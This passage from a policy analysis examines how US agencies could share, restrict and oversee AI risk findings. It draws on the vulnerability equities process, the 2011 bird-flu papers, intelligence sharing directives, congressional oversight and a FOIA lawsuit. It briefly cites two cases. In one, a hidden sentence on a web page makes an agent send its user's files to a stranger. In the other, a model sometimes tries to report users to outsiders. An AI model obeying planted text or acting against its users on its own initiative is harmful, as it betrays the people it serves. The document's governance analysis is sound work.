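Despite these faults, the VEP gives agencies that want a flaw repaired a regular chance to object before another agency keeps it secret. The ten reconsidered flaws are evidence that the yearly review can change a decision. A fixed forum with deadlines can therefore weigh interests that a single agency would probably judge in its own favour. The years from 2010 to 2013 suggest that the forum also needs someone senior to make agencies attend.

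Some AI findings could go to the existing board. Suppose the NSA learns that a hidden sentence on a web page makes a popular AI agent send its user's files to a stranger. As with the firewall, the agency could use the flaw against foreign officials or tell the developer. The U.S. Code's definition of a vulnerability, a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, seems broad enough to cover this flaw. But the charter excludes the mere misuse of a device's available features, and an agency that wanted to avoid review could say that feeding text to a model is only misuse of this kind.

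This process is less suited to other findings. If a model gives expert help with viruses, its developer has no single error in the code to correct. Retraining may weaken the ability without removing it, and it does not change existing copies of an open model. The developer may also have known about the ability before the government did. Officials then have to decide which agencies and outside organisations to tell, and the board has little experience of that. CAISI could contribute through Commerce's seat on the board, but the health department, which would have the most to contribute on viruses, has no seat.

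Speed is also a difficulty, and AI is making it worse even for ordinary software flaws. Google researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). They observed attacks on only about one in 431 of the year's flaws. But half of the flaws that AI had probably found could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of the rest. An AI research agent found a flaw in remote-support software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure.

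A board that meets monthly could not debate hundreds of flaws one by one. If rival governments search the same programs with similar AI tools, they will probably also find the same flaws more often, which weakens the case for keeping any of them secret. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, and Michael Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the coming flood of AI-found flaws. The Treasury's new clearinghouse, officially named Gold Eagle (Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026), may help companies with the volume, but deciding which flaws the government keeps for itself is a separate job.

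### Two bird-flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2012. Some scientists thought the true death rate was lower because doctors had missed mild cases. The virus rarely spread between people, and researchers disagreed about whether it could ever do so easily.

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced evidence that H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread through the air between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel through the air between cages. Flu researchers use ferrets because they catch and spread the disease much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a modified H5 surface protein with the virus from the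 2009 flu pandemic. This hybrid also spread through the air but killed none of the ferrets.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

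In the terms used for AI findings, the board wanted to release the conclusion and restrict the method. It had good reasons not to suppress the method entirely, because laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for in poultry samples, and vaccine researchers wanted to check their products against them. Officials therefore said they would create a secure way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need. The editor of *Science* said the journal's cooperation would depend on a clear written plan for doing so.

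### Why the restricted channel never opened

Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments on 20 January 2012, partly to give governments time. In mid-February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, most of them flu specialists, to Geneva to discuss the papers. The group concluded that publishing edited versions of the two papers was not workable. Nobody could say who would hold the full text, who would qualify to read it or on what conditions, and the participants saw no way for many countries to agree on this quickly.

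It was hard even to decide who should receive the list of mutations. A surveillance laboratory in Indonesia or Egypt, where the virus was infecting people, had a stronger practical need for it than most American universities did, but would have to share it with technicians and its health ministry. If every such laboratory received the list, hundreds of people under dozens of legal systems would soon have it. Excluding these laboratories would withhold the warning from the places most likely to need it.

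The law was little help. Under US policy since 1985, the government was supposed to restrict federally funded basic research only by classifying it. The policy had no category for a paper that a foreign health ministry could read but the public could not. Classification would have shut out most of the people the plan was meant to serve, and Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands in any case. If a US agency had kept unclassified copies, it might also have had to fight requests for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April.

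### The vote to publish

The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The lack of a channel was only one reason for the reversal. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die, which made the result less frightening than early news reports had suggested. The board also heard new evidence that the findings could help surveillance, and decided that the revised papers would not immediately enable someone to cause harm. The day before the vote, the US government had issued a new policy on reviewing risky research. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed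 publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to favour publication.

Even so, the lack of a restricted channel limited the board's options. By March it could either recommend publishing everything or leave the surveillance laboratories without the details, and members who preferred something in between could not vote for it. The Geneva meeting had failed to settle who would hold the text, who could read it and on what terms. Those questions take months to negotiate, so a restricted channel has to be set up before there is a finding to share.

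The case for preparing early is even stronger with AI. Repeating the ferret experiments would have taken a skilled team, a secure laboratory and a lot of time, so not many people could have used the method during the few months of argument in 2012. Someone who obtains a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can use it the same day. But the prompt may be worthless after the developer's next update, while a list of mutations stays useful to an attacker for as long as the virus exists. A channel for sharing prompts might need to keep them secret for only a few weeks.

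Sharing among US agencies should also be easier than the sharing the WHO group attempted. The two flu teams were academics who wanted to publish, and many of their most important readers worked for foreign governments. When CAISI tests a model, the government produces the report, can classify it if it meets the criteria, and can send it to cleared staff in other agencies under existing rules. The flu case is more relevant when a finding has to reach hospitals, companies or foreign laboratories, where most staff have no clearance and no agreement with the agency that holds the finding.

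## Which intelligence rules would work for AI findings?

Searchable descriptions, named stewards, written refusals and tearlines could probably all work for AI findings with modest changes. An appeal board would help if it could decide within days, but the intelligence community's board takes weeks. Originator control is the worst fit, because it can stop people who receive a warning from acting on it.

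The directives behind these rules do not mention AI test results. The AI equivalents in the table are inferences from how each rule works, not official proposals.

| Intelligence rule | AI equivalent | What it would solve | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable descriptions | A catalogue listing the model, its version, the type of danger and the test date, without prompts or transcripts | A health official could find a relevant test without knowing anyone at CAISI | No sharing directive makes CAISI or CISA list findings, and the catalogue would be worth stealing |
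| Named steward | One senior official at each testing agency who decides who may read its findings | Other agencies would know whom to ask | Joint tests have several owners, and CAISI has no permanent leader |
| Written refusals | A statement of the specific harm that sharing with this reader could do | Officials could not refuse out of habit | An agreement with the developer may forbid sharing before anyone weighs the risk |
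| Appeal board | A panel from the testing agencies and the departments that need findings | Someone other than the holder would judge the need | Only the White House has authority over all these agencies |
| Tearlines | Separate versions for testers, cleared staff and the public | Engineers without clearances could protect their systems | A useful description of a short prompt may give the prompt away |
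| Originator control | The tester's or developer's consent before a finding goes further | Companies might hand over more | Readers might need permission to fix their own systems |

The catalogue would probably help most, since an agency can't request a finding it has never heard of. An entry could read: "Commercial model, version of 3 February 2027. Expert help with growing viruses when safeguards are off. Contact CAISI." A health official could then decide whether to ask for more, while someone who stole the entry would learn little about how to get that help. But officials might classify the complete list, because the entries together could reveal gaps in testing. They could reduce that risk by letting users see only the entries in their own field, much as intelligence agencies control access by job attributes.

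ODNI's test for refusing to share information could apply to AI findings almost unchanged. For example, a CAISI steward could reasonably withhold a working prompt if the requester's office does not use the model and the developer will have a fix within days.

Originator control is a legitimate way to protect trade secrets. A company might describe its training methods to CAISI only if it could veto any further sharing. The veto becomes a problem when it also covers the conclusion or the remedy.

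The US government has already sought a similar restriction on AI models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported in September 2026 that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's AI testing institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The comparison with originator control is an inference, and an imperfect one, because the White House was restricting a company's product rather than its own report. But the drawback is similar, because British testers can't look for flaws the Americans missed while the restriction lasts.

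### Ways in for agencies outside the intelligence community

ICD 501 binds only intelligence agencies, but two companion documents give other departments some access. Both were still on the lists that ODNI had archived in July 2026.

ODNI's *Executive Branch Intelligence Customers* (ICD 404, 2013) directs intelligence agencies to serve "customers" throughout the executive branch. A department can appoint a senior official as its coordinator with the intelligence agencies. When the department explains what it needs, an intelligence agency must respond "in a timely manner" and say how it will meet the need, or why it won't.

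ICD 404 also lets these customers use the appeal process. If CAISI's staff needed an NSA report and thought the NSA had wrongly restricted it, the Commerce Department's coordinator could take the case to the appropriate Sensitive Review Board. The coordinator could also ask for information that does not yet appear in searches. CAISI could therefore contest a refusal much as the Energy Department analyst did in the invented case, but only through an official elsewhere in its department.

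To search for reports directly, staff need accounts on the intelligence agencies' computer systems. ODNI's *Federal Partner Access to Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems*, or ICPG 404.1, explains how a department that has no intelligence office can apply for access to systems holding compartmented intelligence:

- An ODNI official has 30 days to judge whether the department needs access.
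- Security reviewers and the CIA, which runs the service, then have 60 days to respond.
- ODNI must give the department an answer within 120 days of the original request.
- An employee who already has the right clearance should get an account within another 30 days.

A department with nothing in place could wait five months before anyone logged on. Even then, the agency that wrote a report could refuse access to it. A department that fails the security review can appeal, but all three members of the appeal board must agree to let it in. An approved department must renew its access every five years.

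Five months is too long to wait after a dangerous test result, but the process could work well for a department that applies in advance. Commerce and the health department appear to qualify, since neither contains an intelligence agency, and either may already have accounts. CISA probably does not qualify, because its parent department, Homeland Security, contains two intelligence agencies, so CISA would have to rely on Homeland Security's arrangements. This is an interpretation of the definition in ICPG 404.1, which does not name CISA.

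Both documents cover intelligence sent to other departments. Neither requires CAISI to send its findings to intelligence agencies or gives the NSA a way to search CAISI's files.

CAISI could partly solve this by giving copies of its findings to an intelligence agency. In ICD 501, ODNI defines collected information to include anything an agency holds or obtains that may be relevant to an intelligence agency's work. If CAISI gave the NSA a report on a model's hacking ability, the NSA would arguably have to make its copy searchable, and analysts at Energy, the Treasury and the FBI could find it. The NSA could still object that the test was not "intelligence-related". CAISI would also lose some control, because an NSA steward would decide which analysts could read the copy.

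Civilian agencies can also make their own agreements. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announced one with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. CAISI agreed to support the evaluation of AI on USAi, a platform through which federal agencies can adopt AI tools. The agreement concerns procurement rather than secret findings, but it could be a useful template. If CAISI found a flaw in a model on the platform, it could alert every agency using the model there through the General Services Administration.

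### What agreements with companies should allow

Intelligence agencies often control the reports they write, but a developer may own much of the material in an AI finding. The nondisclosure terms that Executive Order 14409 allows could therefore block sharing before a steward has a decision to make.

ICD 501 requires an intelligence agency that gets information from a corporation, another department or a foreign government to try to hold it on terms that let authorised staff across the intelligence community find and read it. ODNI also tells agency heads to seek such terms in commercial contracts "to the greatest extent possible".

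This duty matters more as the NSA's role in AI testing grows. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. If the agency signs access agreements with them, ICD 501 would seem to require it to ask for terms that allow sharing with other intelligence agencies.

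But the NSA is only required to ask, and a developer can refuse. The duty also covers only sharing with intelligence staff, so an agreement could satisfy ICD 501 and still prevent the NSA from telling CISA, CAISI or the health department. ICD 501 does not require CAISI to seek similar terms in its own agreements. ODNI's January 2025 directive, *Strengthen, Expand, and Diversify Intelligence Community Engagements*, commits intelligence agencies to more regular work with organisations outside government, but it does not bind CAISI either.

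A better agreement would set separate sharing rules for each part of a finding. It could let the government send the conclusion and the remedy to any federal agency with a work-related reason to see them, limit prompts and transcripts to named testing teams, and keep training methods within the team that ran the test. The developer could receive a list of everyone who got the finding. These terms are a suggestion based on ICD 501, and they would work only if officials negotiated them before the first test.

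Developers may show the government less if they expect many agencies to read their worst results. Egan and colleagues report that lawyers advised one leading company not to help the government assess chemical, biological, nuclear and similar risks, because doing so might expose it to liability or regulation. They also describe how critics attacked Anthropic after it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders. Several competitors' models showed the same tendency in later tests.

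Egan and colleagues suggest exploring protection from liability as an incentive to report findings. That could bring in more findings, but if the protection were too broad, a developer could report a serious flaw, leave it unfixed and avoid liability. Congress could limit the protection to developers that make a reasonable effort to fix the flaws they report.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

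Developers can change their models every few weeks. Egan and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the resulting AI Action Plan. At that rate, the tasks would become about 40 percent longer during an eight-week dispute over a report. Task length doesn't directly measure danger, but a finding that a model can't yet do something harmful could become misleading while officials argue over who may read it.

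According to Egan and colleagues, abilities that first appear in the most advanced models reliably appear soon afterwards in foreign, cheaper or openly downloadable models. Keeping an ability secret may therefore protect the public only briefly. Telling the health department early gives hospitals and laboratories more time to prepare before those other models have it.

An AI catalogue would need some details that intelligence reports often don't need. Each entry should give the exact version tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether anyone has tested it since. The steward could review each restriction whenever the developer changes the model, and at least every three months. The yearly review that US agencies use for secret software flaws would be too infrequent for most prompts.

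If a university independently publishes the same prompt, the steward should stop restricting it unless the government's version includes more information. Otherwise criminals could read the prompt online while agencies waited for permission to discuss it. The steward should be more careful with details that remain useful after a fix, such as a general technique for finding new prompts.

These reviews would cost money. CAISI would have to retest models to know whether its old findings still held, which would leave less time for testing new models. With a limited budget, it would make sense to start with the findings that other agencies were relying on.

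### Deadlines that fit the 30-day window

The dispute process in ODNI's ICPG 501.2 allows 40 business days before a case reaches the DNI. Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, with a model before trusted partners receive it. The order does not use ICPG 501.2, so the comparison is an inference, but a dispute on the intelligence timetable could take nearly twice as long as that window to reach the DNI.

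In the earlier example, a developer plans to give its model to banks on 1 March 2027, and government access starts on 30 January. On Friday 12 February, testers confirm that the model can break into a common type of industrial controller, and the Energy Department's intelligence office requests their report that day. Allowing for a public holiday, the steward could wait until 1 March to refuse the request, when the banks would already be receiving the model. The case might not reach the DNI until 12 April.

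The deadlines in the last two columns of the next table are illustrative and do not come from any official document. They assume that testers need about two weeks to produce a result and that the developer needs some time to respond.

| Step | Intelligence rules | Ordinary AI finding | Urgent AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a confirmed finding | No fixed deadline | 1 business day | Same day |
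| Answer a request | 10 business days | 2 business days | 24 hours |
| Consult the requester and try to settle | 15 business days | 2 business days | Skip this step |
| Make a final decision | Up to 15 business days to check the file, then no deadline | 2 business days | 24 hours |

If the Energy Department requested the report as soon as it appeared in the catalogue, it would have a final decision by 24 February. The developer and the agencies would then have two full working days before the banks received the model. That could be enough time to block a particular attack, since OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them. Retraining a model would take longer, so the developer might have to postpone the release.

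Agencies already work to limits this short when they answer urgent ORCON requests and notify one another of software flaws.

A deadline also needs a consequence, because otherwise the easiest way for the steward to refuse a request would be to ignore it. If the steward did not answer in time, the requester could automatically receive the conclusion and the remedy, while the method stayed restricted.

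Short deadlines can also cause problems. A steward with 24 hours to decide may refuse a reasonable request out of caution, or approve a dangerous one without reading it carefully. Someone would have to be on duty at weekends, which is harder for CAISI than for the NSA. Approving likely readers before testing began would help, because stewards would then only have to decide on unexpected requests.

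### Repairs that only a company can make

Even perfect sharing among agencies would not fix most flaws, because only the developer can retrain a commercial model, and usually only the company running an AI agent can stop it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the government's October 2026 guidance on AI incidents recommends that companies plan how to shut agents down, preserve the evidence investigators need, and check that an agent's monitors, logs and network limits work before restarting it.

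Each entry in an AI catalogue should record whether anyone has told the developer, who did so and when. This would reveal cases, which ICD 501 does not address, where several agencies read a warning and each assumes another has passed it on. Developers and operators should also be free to make repairs without the further permission that readers of ORCON material may need before taking operational action.

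Sometimes the government is the operator. Egan and colleagues point out that CISA can issue emergency directives that require civilian agencies to act within hours or days. In 2024, it gave agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product after the maker disclosed a critical flaw. CISA could in principle similarly order agencies to disconnect a dangerous AI agent. Its directives do not cover military and intelligence systems, but the NSA has similar powers over those.

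CISA makes its directives public, so an order to disconnect an AI agent would also alert attackers that something was wrong. Like an unclassified tearline, the order could omit the method of attack. But CISA would have to know about the flaw before it could use its emergency powers to issue the order, and a testing agreement could prevent the NSA from telling it.

### Proposals for sharing inside government

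The most detailed published proposals come from Egan and colleagues, who wrote in November 2025, seven months before Executive Order 14409. Their one comparison with intelligence is that strict need-to-know rules can make officials too cautious, as they did before the September 11 attacks. Their report recommends several changes that would affect how findings move between agencies.

One proposal would have CAISI lead the government's work on AI risks, with a budget of $59.2 million a year. Other agencies would keep their own specialists and use CAISI as a central source of technical advice. Every department would then know where to ask about a model. CAISI also already has agreements with developers.

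Events since then have made the proposal harder to carry out. The executive order gave the NSA director the main decision on hacking ability, and CAISI's budget is still $10 million. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Egan and colleagues found that the top salary in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluation was $164,000, while a similar job at OpenAI paid up to $370,000 plus shares. More money would help with hiring, but CAISI would still lack authority to make the NSA share a result.

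Their second proposal is a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. It would be modeled on the Cyber Response Group, which President Obama created in 2016. That group's senior officials meet regularly to settle problems between agencies, and they can set up a separate team for a major attack, as they did after hackers compromised SolarWinds software in 2020.

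The Super Intelligence Force now does part of this job. But a committee of senior officials can't review every request for a test report, and it may hear only about findings that someone already considers important. A searchable catalogue would also include routine results that only a hospital specialist would recognise as important.

Egan and colleagues also want agencies to prepare playbooks that list who has the power to act on each type of AI risk. A playbook could include classified material and name the officials who must hear about a finding. But it could go out of date. The government's plan for responding to major cyberattacks, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantial revision. An AI playbook would need an owner and regular exercises of the kind Egan and colleagues recommend for incident response.

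For sharing beyond government, Egan and colleagues propose including AI developers in an information-sharing centre that Homeland Security was assigned to create under the AI Action Plan. Infrastructure companies would use it to exchange warnings about AI threats. The centre could get remedies to utilities quickly, but its broad membership would make it a poor place to share working attack methods. Its members also need legal protection for what they share. The main law providing that protection lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when Egan and colleagues finished their report.

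Proposals from 2026 deal less directly with sharing. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI results on "institutional faith" alone, and called for verifiable evidence. It had also objected to one NSA official both setting the threshold for dangerous models and applying it. This objection supports wider sharing within government, because a second agency could check the NSA's decisions only if it received the test evidence. However, each additional checker could leak the method. Giving one other qualified team access would add much less risk than circulating the full results to every interested agency.

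In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an issue brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) proposes that Congress create a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technical staff. This would help agencies that receive findings but have nobody who can interpret them, a problem that sharing rules can't solve. But part-time staff who also worked for AI companies might see competitors' secrets, so agencies would have to keep them away from some reports.

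A body such as Egan and colleagues' working group could also judge disputes between intelligence and civilian agencies, which would fill a gap in the existing rules. If the NSA refused to give the health department a report, the final appeal under ICD 404 would go to the DNI, who heads the intelligence community that includes the NSA. ICD 404 would provide no appeal if CAISI refused to share a finding with the NSA. A small panel from both sides could decide such cases by majority vote, as the board for software flaws does. It would need a member from the health department, which that board lacks, and someone with authority to rule on urgent requests between meetings.

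## Who can check findings that the public cannot see?

Congress has the strongest legal right to see secret AI risk findings. But agencies generally must volunteer information only to its two intelligence committees, and only about intelligence activities. Testing an American company's model may not count as one. Auditors, inspectors general and judges can also examine many secret records, though officials can sometimes block or delay them. Members of the public must rely on the Freedom of Information Act. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy used it to seek the White House's AI testing framework, the government released 132 almost entirely redacted pages and then refused to release the framework itself.

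Executive Order 14409 adds no new form of oversight. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks that the order gives to agencies, and none involves reporting to Congress. The general oversight laws still apply, because an executive order can't override a statute.

### The intelligence committees and the Gang of Eight

The National Security Act requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The Director of National Intelligence and the heads of intelligence agencies must also give either committee related information when it asks. They may take care to protect exceptionally sensitive matters, but the act gives them no authority to refuse on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure.

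The act does not fully define "intelligence activities". An NSA report on foreign hackers who manipulate a coding model clearly comes from such activities. An NSA test of an American company's unreleased model might not count as one, for the same reason a lawyer could argue that it falls outside ICD 501. An NSA director would still be unwise to rely on that argument, since the intelligence committees write the annual bill that authorises the agency's intelligence spending. The armed services committees can also ask for the results, because the NSA is part of the defence department.

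Some briefings go only to the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The President may limit notice of a covert action to these eight people in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". The President must give reasons, and within 180 days must either inform the full committees or explain why the limit is still essential.

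Covert action means secretly influencing events abroad, so this provision gives no basis for sharing a model's test scores with only eight people. Presidents have still used similar briefings for other secrets, including the NSA's warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks. The members of Congress usually attend without staff and can't discuss what they hear with colleagues. They could learn that a model had crossed the government's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, but without a technical adviser they would struggle to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

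An intelligence committee that thinks the public should know something can vote to release it. The President has five days to object, after which the full chamber can decide. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. A committee could release a test's conclusion this way while keeping the prompts secret.

### Other committees

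The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee NIST, and therefore CAISI. The homeland security committees oversee CISA. These committees have no general right to be "fully and currently informed", so they have to know what to ask for. They can hold hearings and, with the support of a majority or the chair, issue subpoenas, but litigation over a subpoena can take years.

The executive branch lets members of Congress receive classified information by virtue of their election, but their staff need clearances. An agency could therefore brief the Science Committee's members on a test while excluding the aides best able to understand it.

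The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. An official therefore can't cite the act's trade secrets exemption to refuse a committee's request, although the committee might agree to keep the secrets confidential. The Justice Department has long interpreted this provision as covering committees and their chairs. A minority-party member who requests a document alone has little more legal claim to it than any other requester.

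A report marked ORCON cannot be shared further without the consent of the agency that wrote it. In its guidance, ODNI asks intelligence agencies to continue pre-approving such reports for congressional oversight committees, and to do so more often where feasible. The 24-hour limit for answering urgent requests also applies to requests made on a committee's behalf.

Suppose CISA holds an ORCON report from the NSA, and the House Homeland Security Committee asks CISA for a copy. CISA would need the NSA's permission to hand it over. The NSA could refuse within 24 hours and still comply with the guidance. CISA might be able to appeal, but ODNI's procedure gives the committee no appeal, so the committee would have to use its own powers, such as a subpoena. The guidance also leaves "oversight committees" undefined, so an NSA official might apply the 24-hour deadline only to the intelligence committees.

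### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO, the congressional auditor, has a general right to federal agencies' records and can sue an agency that refuses. The law makes an exception for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence activities that the President designates. ODNI's directive on GAO's access to intelligence agencies, ICD 114 (2011), is meant to settle access questions without a lawsuit. Under the directive, agencies may not refuse GAO categorically or withhold information only because the intelligence budget paid for the programme. But they generally don't have to support a GAO review of "core" work, defined as collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations, and intelligence funding.

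The NSA could call its AI benchmark an analytical technique, but GAO could reply that measuring a commercial product is not intelligence analysis. The directive does not apply to CAISI, so a committee could ask GAO to examine how CAISI tested models, which agencies it told and whether they acted. The audit would probably take a year or more. It could reveal a pattern of findings that never reached the right agency, but it would come too late to stop the release of a particular model.

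Inspectors general investigate their own departments and have a right to see nearly all of the departments' records. The Commerce Department's inspector general could assign staff with security clearances to compare CAISI's transcripts with its final reports and check that nobody had softened a conclusion. The Commerce Secretary has no special power to stop such an inquiry on national security grounds, but the secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security and the Treasury do, and Congress must be told when they use it. The DNI can also block an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must send the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days.

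A finding that passed from CAISI to the NSA and then to CISA would involve three departments, so their inspectors general would have to cooperate to trace its whole path. The President can also remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

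### What a whistleblower may do

An intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not disagreements about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly after notifying the agency and getting instructions on how to protect the classified information.

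If an NSA official lowered a model's score so that its developer could release it sooner, a tester could reasonably report this as an urgent concern. But a complaint that the official threshold was too high would probably count as a policy disagreement, even if the tester was right about the danger.

Officials can also dispute what the law covers. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint from Congress about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers had advised that the call was not an intelligence activity. Congress received the complaint only after the dispute became public.

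CAISI's employees have somewhat different rights because they work outside the intelligence community. They can take classified evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. Since 2019 the law has also protected them if they take such evidence to Congress, as long as the head of a non-intelligence agency classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. A tester could therefore take a finding that the Commerce Secretary had classified directly to the Science Committee, but this protection would not cover a finding classified by the NSA. As the NSA takes over more of the testing, fewer findings will qualify. None of these laws protects someone who gives a classified finding to a newspaper.

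### What agencies may withhold from the public

People who request records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if an agency withholds them. The Act has nine exemptions, and four matter most for AI findings. Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any nonexempt part of the record that it can reasonably separate.

Exemption 1 protects classified information. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, it applies only if officials followed the procedures and met the substantive tests in the President's classification order when they classified the record.

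Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires agencies to keep secret. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the laws that courts have accepted for this purpose. The National Security Act's protection for intelligence sources and methods often overlaps with Exemption 1. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarizes a case about a letter from two senators, in which the court treated both exemptions as raising the same question of whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. For AI, the more important law may be the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts from disclosure certain details of threats and defences that companies share with the government.

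Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government, such as a developer's training methods. Exemption 5 covers privileged records, including internal deliberations and legal advice. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, critics call its protection of deliberations the "withhold it because you want to" exemption. Agencies may choose to release deliberative records, so withholding them is partly the officials' choice.

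Judges reviewing an agency's refusal to release records are supposed to consider the matter afresh, but they usually defer to the agency's statements about national security if those are plausible and specific. One court upheld the CIA's refusal to release 52 photographs and videos of Osama bin Laden's death and burial because the images might inflame his followers. Another let the Army withhold a compilation of unclassified ratings of its combat units because the ratings together would have revealed the Army's overall strength.

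Judges sometimes reject weak explanations. In 2019 a federal court in Washington stopped the FBI from using Exemption 1 for some redactions because the FBI had not explained how disclosure would harm relations with a foreign country. A judge can also read the records privately, and is more likely to when there are few. But courts let agencies decide whether the public interest in a properly classified record outweighs the harm from releasing it.

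Other lawsuits can challenge what officials do with a finding. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models that month. A company that loses a product can show a court a concrete injury, but a hospital that never hears of a dangerous finding has little chance of bringing a case, because it doesn't know that anyone withheld a warning.

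### The Protect Democracy case

On 7 August 2026, four days after the White House announced that it had completed the testing framework, Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked four agencies for the framework's complete text, among other records. The requests went to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

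Protect Democracy had reason to expect a long wait. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 information requests for the spring quarter, when it received only 13 new ones. The normal deadline for answering the group's request was 4 September, but agencies have only ten days to decide whether to speed up an urgent request. The group sued on 1 September, and its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster handling.

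Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would soon lose their value because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. Congress was also about to decide whether to extend the 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat information. A senior official had said that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law. The complaint added that independent evaluators were trying to learn from the July attack on Hugging Face but had no way to know whether the government's review tested for the same behaviour.

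The group wanted the framework's text, the terms for participants, their identities, and the criteria for granting access to models. It said it was not seeking classified information, such as the benchmark or the threshold for a covered frontier model. It cited an unnamed White House official who had told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House also argued it had legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation private.

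By 15 September the White House science office had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost nothing in them except the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. The rest was almost entirely redacted. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, Gold Eagle's terms of participation, the documents identifying "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information reported that they had reached an agreement over the records in September.

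On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied by letter, on behalf of all four agencies, that it was withholding every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which lists each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, but The Information independently confirmed the refusal.

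| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages identifying trusted partners to AI developers, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

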